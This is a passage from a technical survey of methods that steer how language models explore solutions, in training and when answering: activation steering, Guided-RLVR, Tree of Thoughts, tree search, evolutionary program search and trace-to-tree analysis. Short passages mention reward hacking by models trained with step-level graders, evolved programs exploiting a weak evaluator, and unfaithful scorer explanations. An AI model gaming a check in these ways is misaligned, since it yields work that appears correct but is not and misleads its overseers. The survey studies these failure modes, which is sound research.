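The push can also bypass the text. In Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, the rollouts differ because the researchers alter the model's activations while it writes. They pair correct and incorrect rollouts on the same problem, subtract the incorrect one's average activations from the correct one's, and sort the differences into three clusters. The average of each cluster gives a direction, v, scaled to length 1. In later rollouts they replace the activations h at one layer with

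h + 0.5 × v

Of the eight rollouts on a problem, two use each direction and two run normally. After training, the model runs without any steering.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 4.9 points higher than with GRPO for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 1.9 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter version. These figures do not measure coverage. The directions run from wrong answers towards right ones, so they may help by making rollouts correct more often, even if the rollouts do not become more varied.

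### Guided-RLVR, step by step

Yang and colleagues steer rollouts with single words. A small neural network, the controller, takes the model's activations as input and picks a type of word to promote. Of the ten rollouts for each problem, eight are steered, one uses normal sampling, and one always takes the most likely token.

The controller intervenes only at the end of a sentence, and only if the model is unusually uncertain about what comes next. The entropy must exceed the highest value at the last three sentence ends, plus a margin that grows during training. If those values were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, an entropy of 0.55 would be too low. There is also a minimum gap between interventions.

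The controller then chooses one of six categories:

| Category | Words | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Wait | Reconsider a step |
| Progression | Then | Go on to the next step |
| Causality | Therefore, Hence | Draw a consequence |
| Causal reflection | Since, Because | Give a reason |
| Contrast | But, However | Introduce an opposing point |
| Hypothesis | If | Make an assumption |

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers train the controller to predict which category came next at 600,000 sentence ends in DeepSeek-R1's traces. The controller therefore starts out imitating a stronger model, help that the other methods in the comparison did not get.

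Next, the program raises the chosen word's score so that its probability becomes 0.5. For a word with probability p and a target of t, the exact increase is

δ = log [t ÷ (1 − t)] + log [(1 − p) ÷ p]

If "Wait" has a probability of 0.02, δ is log 49, or about 3.9. The program approximates (1 − p) ÷ p as 1 ÷ p, which makes little difference for rare words, but a word that starts at 0.4 ends up at 0.63 instead of 0.5. The model then samples as usual, so it writes the promoted word only about half the time.

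A correct rollout on a mathematics problem earns a small bonus if it contains a promoted word that the model actually sampled. The bonus depends on perplexity, or more exactly on how much the reasoning raises the probability of the answer:

Δ = average log probability of the answer's tokens with the reasoning − the same average without it

If the answer is a single token with probability 0.01 given the problem alone and 0.9 after the reasoning, Δ is log 90, or 4.5. The researchers rescale Δ within the group, so the bonus never exceeds 0.002. As in Wan and colleagues' method, a bonus of this size matters mostly when the other rewards in a group are equal. The bonus also rewards reasoning that makes its own answer predictable, so a completely conventional solution can earn it.

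The same advantages train both the controller and the model. The controller learns to favour categories that came before successful answers, and the model learns from the whole rollout, including the promoted words. The model's update uses its probabilities without the boost and does not correct for the steering that produced the rollout.

Zeng and colleagues do correct for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its unsteered probability to its steered one, up to a cap. If steering raised a word's probability from 0.02 to 0.5, its update would be multiplied by 0.04. A full correction would roughly restore the average update of ordinary sampling, including its bias towards common strategies. Without the correction, the model can learn to write the promoted words itself, but it also trains on text it would not have produced alone. When Yang and colleagues excluded the steered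 positions from the model's update, pass@1 on the MATH benchmark fell from 65.6% to 63.8%, so learning at those positions may account for part of the gain.

The controller has no role once training ends.

### How large the gains are

Yang and colleagues tested Guided-RLVR with two models, two training algorithms and five benchmarks. They compared it with the plain algorithm, with ENT and with REP, their name for Tuyls and colleagues' method. Guided-RLVR had the highest average in all four combinations of model and algorithm, 1.1 to 2.8 points above the best alternative.

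These leads can come from very few problems, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GRPO, Guided-RLVR averaged 1.1 points more than REP. In 128 attempts it solved one more problem than REP on each of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and those three problems account for nearly three-quarters of the lead. Scores from single attempts are even less reliable. One of Wan and colleagues' models scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 in a single pass and averaged 44.4% over 16 passes.

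The gains over plain GRPO look much larger with Qwen3-4B. Guided-RLVR solved 25 of the 2024 AIME problems in 128 attempts, and GRPO solved 19. Their average accuracy per attempt was 41.2% and 15.9%, respectively. But Wan and colleagues' GRPO version of Qwen3-4B averaged 37.5% on the same exam, and their model averaged 20.6% before training. The two teams used different amounts of training data, and probably different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, Yang and colleagues' GRPO baseline seems to have been weak, and a stronger one would have left less room for improvement.

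Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 500 MATH problems:

| Version | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| Full method | 65.6 | 80.6 |
| Random steering word | 63.4 | 77.2 |
| Always "Wait" | 63.9 | 78.2 |
| No entropy threshold | 62.1 | 79.2 |
| No perplexity bonus | 62.0 | 79.6 |
| No initial training on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 64.0 | 79.6 |

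Inserting random words, or always inserting "Wait", raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered coverage, so interrupting the model is not enough to widen its search. Without the entropy threshold, the model's entropy was well above its starting level by the end of training, and coverage was slightly lower than with plain GRPO. With 16 attempts per problem, the full method solved six more problems out of 500 than GRPO did, and most of the reduced versions were within one or two problems of GRPO. These results suggest that the parts work better together, but the differences are too small to rank the parts by importance.

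On MATH, the models trained with the rival methods, ENT and REP, surprisingly produced less varied text and equations than plain GRPO at every budget from 8 to 128 attempts. Guided-RLVR scored higher than GRPO on both measures, with 0.70 against 0.60 for text and 0.16 against 0.13 for equations at 128 attempts. The lower diversity under ENT and REP is hard to reconcile with Tuyls and colleagues' report that their bonus improves diversity, especially since both teams trained the same model. The discrepancy may arise because the bonus rewards differences in activations, which need not produce different sentences or equations.

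### Measures of diversity that disagree

Diversity scores depend on the measure, even for two solutions that share a plan. The 24 puzzle solutions (11 − 5) × (8 ÷ 2) and ((11 − 5) × 8) ÷ 2 each take three equations, and only 11 − 5 = 6 appears in both. Li and colleagues divide the number of distinct equations by the total, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. Yang and colleagues take the share of an attempt's equations that appear in no other attempt, which gives 2/3, or 0.67. Both papers report "equation" diversity, but their figures are not comparable. Both measures score the pair as quite different, despite the shared plan.

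For every model they trained, Li and colleagues used eight attempts per problem to measure the variety of equations, the variety of words and phrases, and the average distance between attempts in an embedding space. The table shows some of their results, averaged over six benchmarks. The "Unlikely" method lowers the reward for responses the model is already likely to produce. R1-Zero-Div adds an entropy term to successful rollouts.

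| Model | pass@8 | Equations | Wording | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 44.2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.080 |
| 0.5B, GRPO | 45.4 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.057 |
| 0.5B, TAR | 46.9 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.073 |
| 0.5B, Unlikely | 40.9 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.133 |
| 0.5B, R1-Zero-Div | 18.9 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.202 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 60.2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.055 |
| 1.5B, Unlikely | 56.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.098 |

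Of the versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues tested, the Unlikely model had the least varied equations and wording, but it was more than twice as diverse as GRPO by embedding distance. The larger Unlikely model had more varied wording than GRPO but less varied equations. The method could therefore appear to widen or narrow the search, depending on which measure a researcher reported.

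Mistakes can also raise the diversity scores. The small R1-Zero-Div model almost never repeated an equation, but it solved only 18.9% of problems in eight attempts. Counting only correct attempts removes some of this effect, but the measures still disagree. On the AMC problems, R1-Zero-Div's correct attempts had the most varied equations (1.00) and the least varied wording (0.25) of any 0.5-billion-parameter model. That comparison uses very few problems, because the measures require two correct attempts and the model solved only 10 of the 40 problems even once.

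A model can get high diversity scores by learning very little. When Li and colleagues removed the part of TAR that decides when to replay a solution, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed close to its starting point. All three diversity scores rose, but pass@8 fell from 61.1% to 58.7%. Wan and colleagues avoid these formulas by asking GPT-5.2 to rate the variety of a set of solutions from 1 to 10. This could in principle distinguish differences in strategy from differences in wording, but the rating depends on how well GPT-5.2 judges mathematics.

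Diversity scores are most useful alongside coverage, and none of their formulas counts strategies. TAR and Guided-RLVR improve slightly on GRPO in both diversity and coverage.

### What a reader could learn from each method

The researchers designed these methods to raise benchmark scores, so any comparison of how readable they make the search must be inferred from how the methods work. The methods could leave quite different records of the search.

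Guided-RLVR leaves the clearest log of individual decisions. For each intervention, a developer can record the sentence, the model's entropy, the promoted word and whether the model wrote it. In Yang and colleagues' summary of 1,523 interventions, "Because" accounted for about a third, and "Wait", "But", "However" and "If", the words most likely to open a new branch, together made up slightly less than a third. Much of the steering therefore seems to push the model toward a reason or a next step instead of a different approach. Rollouts were correct 58% of the time after "But" and 66% to 74% of the time after the other words. Yang and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to the words themselves, because the controller chooses them in different situations.

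An abstraction in RLAD can be much more informative than a single word. A reader who sees "Look for two factors of 24" knows what to expect next and can check whether the solution does it, while "Wait" signals only a change of some kind. Shen and colleagues' openings are also readable, and a developer knows exactly where the weaker model's text ends, but most of the openings contain little that would explain the rest of the solution.

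TAR's replay weights identify which correct solutions are becoming less likely, and at which tokens. A developer could read those solutions during training to see what the model is losing, which none of the other methods shows.

Novelty scores are less informative. Tuyls and colleagues' bonus can show that a rollout's activations are unusual for its group, but the reader has to work out why. Half of Wan and colleagues' score is easier to interpret, because a developer could list the formulas that appear in only one rollout. The activation shifts are the hardest to interpret. Zeng and colleagues say they do not assume their directions correspond to anything a person could name. The steered rollout is still ordinary text, but a reader can't tell from it which shift was applied.

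Even when a direction is named, the model may not take it. It can write "Wait" and then repeat the same calculation, or receive an abstraction and solve the problem some other way. The logs also cover only training. Someone who later sees "Because" in the finished model's trace cannot tell whether the model would have written it without the steering.

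## Experiments that steer the search when the model is answering

A developer can change how a trained model searches without changing its weights. An outer program can control how many attempts the model makes, where each one starts, which partial solutions it extends and which answer is returned. Unlike steering during training, this adds computation to every question.

### Many attempts, one answer

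The simplest method is a majority vote among independent attempts, also called self-consistency. It needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%, more attempts make the vote more likely to return a wrong answer. A perfect verifier given 20 of these attempts would find a correct one about 99% of the time.

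Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured this gap in *Tree of Thoughts*, using GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles from the Game of 24. (They are a different team from the one behind the two-stage account of RLVR.) A single attempt with written reasoning solved 4% of the puzzles, and a vote among 100 attempts solved 9%. But at least one of the 100 attempts was correct on 49% of the puzzles. As in Countdown, different correct expressions can split the vote. GPT-4 was far weaker than current reasoning models, so the gaps between methods matter more here than the scores.

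### Eight attempts and two strategies

Even with a perfect verifier, independent attempts may mostly repeat one strategy. Suppose a model has eight attempts and uses strategy A 90% of the time and strategy B 10%. If A succeeds 1% of the time and B 50%, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. The probability that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.941⁸ ≈ 0.39. If a program makes the model try each strategy four times, that probability is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94.

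| Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Independent sampling | Four attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 38.5% | 94.0% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 79.6% | 59.0% |

In the second row, the model's habit is good, and forcing variety wastes half the attempts. The model has the same 90:10 preference in both rows, so a developer can't choose a method from the model's diversity alone. If the developer doesn't know which row applies, the even split is safer because its worse result is 59%, compared with 38.5% for independent sampling.

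### Listing ideas before solving

A program that splits attempts between strategies needs a list of strategies. *GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) gets this list from the model. The program prompts the model to name one theorem or concept that might help with the problem, then shows it the list so far and prompts it for another. This continues until the list reaches a set length or the model has no more concepts to add. The model then writes several solutions for each concept, with only the problem and that concept in the prompt.

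They tested this on two models with 3 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary repeated sampling, pass@50 improved on average by 21.8% on the MATH benchmark, 11.3% on programming problems and 3.1% on olympiad problems. It also improved by 11.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but these are multiple choice, so lucky guesses are common.

The measure of diversity was the number of distinct concepts across solutions, with a larger model labeling the main concept in each one. GuidedSampling produced 17.63% more distinct concepts on average than repeated sampling. Repeated sampling averaged 3.54 concepts per MATH problem, so an increase of that size would be about 0.6 concepts. Some of the increase may reflect different labels rather than different approaches, because a solution is likely to mention a theorem that the prompt told the model to use.

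The paper's main example has the same weakness. The problem is to find the largest value of (x − y) ÷ (x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). Of 1,000 ordinary attempts, 892 used the AM-GM inequality, which states that the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean. With GuidedSampling, only 77 did. AM-GM does solve the problem, although Handa and colleagues say that relying on it consistently led to a wrong answer. Applied to x⁴, 1, 1 and 1, it gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|x|, and likewise y⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|y|. Adding these gives x⁴ + y⁴ + 6 ≥ 4(x − y), so the fraction is at most 1/4, which it reaches at x = 1, y = −1. The model had chosen a workable theorem and applied it badly. Trying other theorems may still have been the best use of the remaining attempts, but counting concepts doesn't show whether an attempt failed because of its strategy or because of mistakes in carrying it out.

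The method also depends on the model having ideas to list. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged only 1.13 distinct concepts per programming problem, and GuidedSampling made its results worse. With concepts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 7.58, Qwen did better than with repeated sampling. Handa and colleagues derive a rough condition for when the method helps. If a relevant concept multiplies the chance of success by at least k, and irrelevant concepts never lead to a correct answer, the model must name a relevant concept more than 1/k of the time. For example, if a relevant concept triples the success rate, more than a third of the suggestions must be relevant.

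A longer list of concepts also leaves fewer attempts for each one. With a total of 100 calls, adding concepts usually helped at first and then hurt.

### Searching over the first token

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, vary the start of an answer without using words. A model represents each token internally as an embedding, a list of numbers, and their program searches over those numbers:

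1. Take the embedding z of the token that the model would normally write first.
2. Create several starting points near it by adding random noise: x = z + σε.
3. Write a full answer from each starting point, always choosing the likeliest next token, so that the starting point determines the whole answer.
4. Show the answers to the same model and have it write its own. A candidate that agrees with this new answer scores 1, and any other scores 0. Add the total log probability of the candidate's tokens, as a measure of fluency.
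5. Use the scores to predict how well untested starting points would do, and choose the most promising ones for the next round.

The last step is a form of Bayesian optimisation. It ranks each starting point by its expected improvement, the average of max(score − best score so far, 0) over the scores it might get. Suppose the best score so far is 0.70. The first point has a predicted score of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the second has 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Their expected improvements are about 0.02 and 0.08, so the program tries the second point, which has a lower predicted score but a better chance of scoring well above 0.70.

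An 8-billion-parameter Llama model given no worked examples in the prompt scored 79.4% on GSM8K with this method and 73.9% with the best alternative. The search produced the right answer at least once on 91.8% of the questions, compared with at most 85.3% for the two rival methods for which Zhu and colleagues give a figure. On about 12% of the questions, then, the search found the right answer but the program did not return it.

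The verifier contributes less than the description suggests. Without its score, accuracy was still 76.8%, so about half of the lead over the best alternative comes from the noise and the fluency term. The formula also adds the verifier's score to the fluency term, although Zhu and colleagues say that the verifier's score always takes priority and fluency only breaks ties. The total log probabilities of two 200-token answers differ by more than 1 if their log probabilities per token differ by more than 0.005 on average. Unless the program rescales the terms, a fluent wrong answer can often outrank one that the verifier accepted.

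Accuracy fell when the program varied more than the first token, to 75.0% for the first two tokens and 52.2% for the first 20.

### Tree of Thoughts, step by step

The methods described so far set where an attempt begins and then let it run to the end. Yao and colleagues designed Tree of Thoughts to intervene partway through, because many attempts go wrong early. In about 60% of GPT-4's ordinary attempts at the 24 puzzle, the first operation left numbers that could not make 24.

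For this puzzle they used breadth-first search:

1. Store the four starting numbers as the only position.
2. For each stored position, ask the model to propose several next operations, and record the numbers that each would leave.
3. Ask the model three times whether each new position can reach 24, with "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" as the possible verdicts, and combine the three into a score.
4. Keep the five positions with the highest scores and discard the rest.
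5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until three operations are complete, then have the model write the full expression from the best position.

In the puzzle with 2, 5, 8 and 11, the step 11 − 5 = 6 leaves 2, 6 and 8. A model that finds 6 × (8 ÷ 2) = 24 would rate this position "sure", and the search would keep it.

This search solved 74% of the puzzles, and a version that kept one position at each step solved 45%. The best of 100 ordinary attempts solved 49%, but that comparison is not quite fair because Tree of Thoughts made more calls to the model. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it visited about 70 positions per puzzle with four calls for each, or roughly 280 calls, though each call produces less text than a full attempt. The method also needs a capable model, as the weaker GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the puzzles with it. It helped little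 where GPT-4 was already good. For example, a simplified version raised GPT-4's GSM8K score from 86% to 90%.

On small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search. The program fills in the most promising word, asks the model whether every remaining clue is still possible, and backtracks if the model rules one out. They tested it on 20 puzzles, with a limit of 100 steps each:

| Version | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
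|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 4 |
| Full method, with the best position it reached as the output | 67.5% | 7 |
| No pruning | 41.5% | 1 |
| No backtracking | 20% | 1 |

The second row uses the known solutions to pick the output, so it includes solutions that the search found but did not return. Pruning helps overall, but it also discards some solutions. Without pruning, the search reached the correct grid in four puzzles, three of which the full method had failed to solve, but it returned only one of the four grids. GPT-4 sometimes judged a clue impossible even in a correctly completed grid. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete word, for a misspelling of "agenda".

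Yao and colleagues recommend that the program ask for several next steps in one list when each step is short, because the model can see its earlier suggestions and avoid repeating them. When each step is a paragraph, they sample the steps independently. The advice on short steps seems to conflict with Sharon's warning that listed steps tend to be alike, but both could be right, since it is easier to avoid repeating 11 − 5 than to notice that two paragraphs contain the same plan.

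A more recent method, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), randomly chooses which position to extend, with better odds for higher scores, so low-scoring positions still have a chance. It solved 81% of its 24 puzzles using about 15,300 tokens, in a comparison that counted the better of two runs. The paper acknowledges that the method can still spend too long in an unproductive part of the tree.

### Monte Carlo tree search and step-level scores

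The breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts never returns to a position that it has discarded. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs made famous, keeps updating its estimates. Each round has four parts. The program follows promising branches down from the start, adds a new step at the end of one, scores the result, and uses that score to update the average of every position along the path. A common rule for picking a branch is to take the one with the highest

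average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets how much to favour neglected branches. Suppose one branch has an average of 0.6 after ten visits, another has 0.4 after two, and c is 1. The totals are 1.10 and 1.51, so the program explores the second branch next. If that branch keeps scoring badly, its total falls and the program goes back to the first.

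The program can score a partial solution by letting the model finish it and checking the answer, but that takes a lot of compute and needs a verifier. The alternative is a process reward model, a separate model trained to grade individual steps.

Tree search does not always improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. Zhu and colleagues compared their method, Soft Reasoning, with RAP, a Monte Carlo tree search from 2023, on four sets of fairly easy questions. With examples in the prompt, RAP scored 80.7% on GSM8K, while majority voting at its best temperature scored 81.1%. RAP beat majority voting by less than a point on each of the other three sets. RAP read about 16 times as many input tokens as Soft Reasoning and took about eight times as long. This is poor evidence about harder problems, because Zhu and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak result for RAP and looking ahead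 helps little on short word problems.

DeepSeek's researchers reported failures with both techniques in the 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. They tried using tree search to improve the model during training, with a second model scoring partial solutions. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game can from a given position. When they capped the number of continuations at each point, the search got stuck on solutions that were only locally good. They also found it hard to train a scorer accurate enough to guide the search. Step-level rewards had related problems. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is right. A learned grader also invites reward hacking, where the model learns to write steps that score well without being correct.

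These failures concern training. According to the same paper, tree search can still improve answers when a good scorer already exists, and step-level scores are useful for ranking finished attempts.

### When depth beats breadth

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, ask when a program should work on one promising approach (depth) and when it should sample more approaches (breadth). For each approach i, let π be the probability that the model chooses it and θ the probability that it then succeeds. They divide the uncertainty about a problem into three parts:

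- Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about which approaches can solve the problem at all. It depends only on the problem, so a better model would not reduce it.
- Epistemic breadth is the gap between the model's choice of approach and an ideal model's: Σ π* log(π* ÷ π), where π* is the ideal choice.
- Epistemic depth is the gap in carrying out an approach. It is the KL divergence between the ideal success rate and the model's, averaged over the viable approaches with weights π*.

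The example with eight attempts shows how the breadth gap and the depth gap differ. Suppose the ideal model always picks the better strategy and always succeeds with it. When B is better, the breadth gap is log(1 ÷ 0.1) = 2.30 and the depth gap is log(1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.69, so the main problem is the choice of strategy. When only A works, the breadth gap is 0.11 and the depth gap is 1.61, so the main problem is execution. Nobody has an ideal model to compare with, so these quantities are more useful for thinking about a problem than for measuring it.

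Choraria and colleagues then consider a program that spends a share α of its N attempts on exploration and the rest on the best approach it has found. They assume that it can always recognise the best one. With c = −log(1 − θ) for that approach and c_rand for an average attempt, they prove that this beats independent sampling if

α ≤ 1 − c_rand ÷ c

When B is better, c is 0.69 and c_rand is 0.061, so the program could use up to 91% of its attempts for exploration. But B appears in only a tenth of the samples, so it takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That is too many for a budget of eight attempts but well within a budget of 100. Asking for a list of strategies, as GuidedSampling does, might uncover B with far fewer samples.

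The limit on α is stricter than it should be, because the proof assumes that exploratory attempts never solve the problem. If their successes are counted, concentrating on the best approach is better whenever the program has found that approach and it is better than average.

Choraria and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts at each of 1,024 hard mathematics problems. The two depth methods first sampled 32 short openings and kept the six most distinct. After a failed attempt, one method branched at uncertain tokens, and the other had the model criticise its attempt and try again. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

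| Model | Independent sampling | Branching | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 90.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLVR | 68.9 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 85.1 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, instruct | 68.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, RLVR | 72.0 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron-3-30B, base | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Nemotron-3-30B, instruct | 49.9 | 64.4 | 69.4 |

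Choraria and colleagues conclude that depth helps low-diversity models, meaning those with further training, and often harms high-diversity base models. Most results in the table fit this conclusion, but OLMo's base model gained from both depth methods. Qwen's base model lost more than a quarter of its coverage, although its attempts were less varied than those of OLMo's base model (0.35 against 0.40 on their measure of spread). If diversity determined the best method, depth should have harmed OLMo's base model more than Qwen's.

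Room for improvement may explain the gains better. The three models that did best with independent sampling gained almost nothing or got worse, and the one that did worst, Nemotron's instruct version, gained the most. That model often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which Choraria and colleagues say explains both its low starting score and its large improvement. Room for improvement can't explain why two base models got so much worse, so diversity may still matter for them. The researchers also report that changing the prompt substantially altered how well the depth methods worked.

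They extend the theory to a model that writes "Wait" and changes course within a trace. Suppose that it gets two attempts and, after a failure, switches to another approach with probability ρ. Compared with staying put, the chance of success changes by

ρ × Σ π(1 − θ)(average success rate of the other approaches − θ)

If the model in the earlier example always switches after a failure, its chance of success in two attempts rises from 9% to 50% when B is the better strategy, but falls from 32% to 20% when only A works. Prompting a model to reconsider therefore helps only if its failure is a sign that another approach would do better. Choraria and colleagues did not test this part of the theory, because "Wait" may mark either a real change of approach or just rumination.

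### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists what a person has to supply: instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new programs. The system then repeats a cycle, which *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes in detail:

1. Sample a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs.
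2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and the task description.
3. Have a language model write its reasoning and a set of edits to the parent.
4. Apply the edits, run the new program and score it.
5. Store the program and its score in the database, and delete weaker programs if the database is full.

The cycle may run thousands of times. Unlike Tree of Thoughts, it always works with complete programs, so it doesn't need to guess how promising an unfinished one is. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a further advantage in mathematics, where the evolved program can itself be a search procedure. One compute-heavy call to a language model then produces code that tests many candidates with little compute.

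*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies this approach to the combinatorics problem of how many ones fit into a grid of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden pattern. Evolutionary search suits such problems because a program can count the ones and check for the pattern exactly. The paper contrasts AlphaEvolve, which does not change the language model's weights, with TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve.

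Evolution can narrow a search, as training does, because the highest-scoring program's descendants may take over the database. To counter this, AlphaEvolve divides programs into islands, populations that evolve largely separately. It also uses MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one. These types are based on features of the code, so two programs of different types may still use the same idea. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, also gives the model ideas from several earlier programs to combine.

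Later systems change the component that proposes programs. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can limit evolution, much as it limited Qwen in the GuidedSampling experiment. Its system searches the scientific literature before writing code. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) replaces the single model call with coding agents that can plan and use tools, and evolves the agents along with the programs.

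### When the verifier is wrong

Any method that relies on a score can select wrong solutions that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. This problem gets worse as questions get harder. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 2% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are correct, about 72% of the accepted solutions are right. If only 0.1% of attempts are correct, about 5% of the accepted solutions are right. Making more attempts raises the chance that the verifier accepts something, but it doesn't make an accepted solution more likely to be right.

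The verifiers in these experiments are often much less accurate than that. When Zhu and colleagues had a model judge answers to hard arithmetic problems one at a time, its verdicts were right 61% of the time. Having it read several candidates and write its own answer raised this to 78%. Yet the final accuracy on those problems was almost the same, at 28.2% with the better verifier and 28.1% with the weaker one.

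In an evolutionary search, errors can also accumulate. Suppose an evaluator for the grid problem saves time by checking a random 1,000 of the million places where a forbidden pattern could appear. A grid with 100 violations would pass about 90% of the time. Adding 1s to a grid raises its score but also creates violations, so the search would favour grids that break the rule rarely enough to pass the check. Those grids would become the parents of the next generation, and scores would climb without any progress on the problem.

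An exact check prevents this, but many tasks have none. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an evolutionary system, Vesper, in which a second agent reviews each new program and rejects any that exploit the evaluator. This should catch obvious tricks before they spread. But the reviewer is a language model, and a long search may eventually find a trick the reviewer misses.

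### How much of the search a person can follow

Yao and colleagues argue that Tree of Thoughts makes a model's decisions easier to interpret, because the search consists of readable text. The program's log records every candidate, its score and when the program discarded it. In the 24 puzzle, someone could look up when the program dropped 11 − 5 = 6 and which positions it kept instead.

A reader can't tell from the log why the model proposed that operation or why the scorer preferred another. The scorer may write a few sentences before its verdict, but those can be unfaithful, just as any other trace can. A person could explain the "agend" error by looking the word up. But if a scorer wrongly rejects an unfamiliar approach to a research problem, a reader may see only a low score that looks reasonable.

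In GuidedSampling, a reader can see from the concept names what each attempt was supposed to use, but not whether the model used it. Handa and colleagues describe a case, which they say is rare, where the model reached the right answer despite an irrelevant concept. Soft Reasoning gives a reader the least to read, because its program chooses between lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to interpret how changes to these numbers affect the reasoning.

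Evolutionary systems keep the programs themselves, and Vesper also stores a summary and ideas for improvement with each one. A person can trace a program's ancestors and see which edit raised the score. If the result is a grid that an exact check confirms, people can trust the grid without understanding the search. Such a check helps less with oversight, which often concerns what the model considered along the way.

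The number of calls is another obstacle. Tree of Thoughts makes hundreds of calls for one small puzzle, and an evolutionary run may make thousands. If the proposer is a reasoning model, each call can also contain a long search, and a log of candidates and scores records only the result of that search.

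## Studies that map the search in written reasoning

A search program such as Tree of Thoughts logs its branches, but when a reasoning model works on its own, researchers have to reconstruct its branches from the text it writes. In *TsuGO*, this was fairly easy because each branch began with a named Go move. In mathematics or programming, researchers first have to decide where one branch ends and the next begins.

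### Turning a trace into a tree

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LCoT2Tree, a tool that works in five stages. The language model DeepSeek-V3 handles the first, third and fourth.

1. Condense the trace into a numbered list of the steps that lead to the answer, leaving out false starts and checks.
2. Cut the trace into pieces, called thoughts, at cues such as "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
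3. Match each thought to one or more of the numbered steps.
4. Label how each thought relates to the one before it: continuation, exploration of an alternative, backtracking or verification.
5. Build the tree, with one node for each step that a thought covers. If a thought starts at a later step than the latest node, attach it below that node. Otherwise, go back to the most recent node one step earlier and start a new branch there.

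Here is an invented trace for the 24 puzzle with 2, 5, 8 and 11, with letters marking the thoughts:

> (A) 24 is 6 × 4, so I need a 6 and a 4. 8 − 2 = 6. (B) Hmm, that leaves 11 and 5, which can't make 4. (C) Wait, 11 − 5 is also 6, and 8 ÷ 2 = 4. So (11 − 5) × (8 ÷ 2) = 24. (D) Let me verify: 6 × 4 = 24, and each number appears once.

The condensed list might be: (1) aim for 6 × 4, (2) make the 6, (3) make the 4, (4) multiply.

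| Thought | Steps covered | Label | Attached below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | – | The root |
| B | 3 | Continuation | A, step 2 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | Backtracking | A, step 1 |
| D | 4 | Verification | C, step 3 |

The tree has seven nodes below the root and is four levels deep. It splits in two places. One split is a choice between two approaches to making the 6, 8 − 2 and 11 − 5. The other comes from the final check, which gets its own branch because it covers the same step as the answer. Counting branches without looking at their labels therefore overestimates how widely the model searched.

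The attachment rule can also put a thought in the wrong place. Suppose the model tries 3 × 8, switches to 6 × 4, and then returns to 3 × 8. Both plans match step 1, so the tool attaches the new work below the more recent one, 6 × 4. The tree then shows more work on 6 × 4 when the model had gone back to 3 × 8.

### How reliable the labels are

Cue words are a rough guide to where the reasoning changes direction. A model that writes "Start again. Maybe a product" has changed its approach, but neither phrase is on LCoT2Tree's list, so both approaches end up in one thought. A model may also write "Wait" and carry on with the same calculation, which the program then splits into two thoughts. The labelling stage can correct an unnecessary split by calling the new thought a continuation, but it can't add a split that the program missed.

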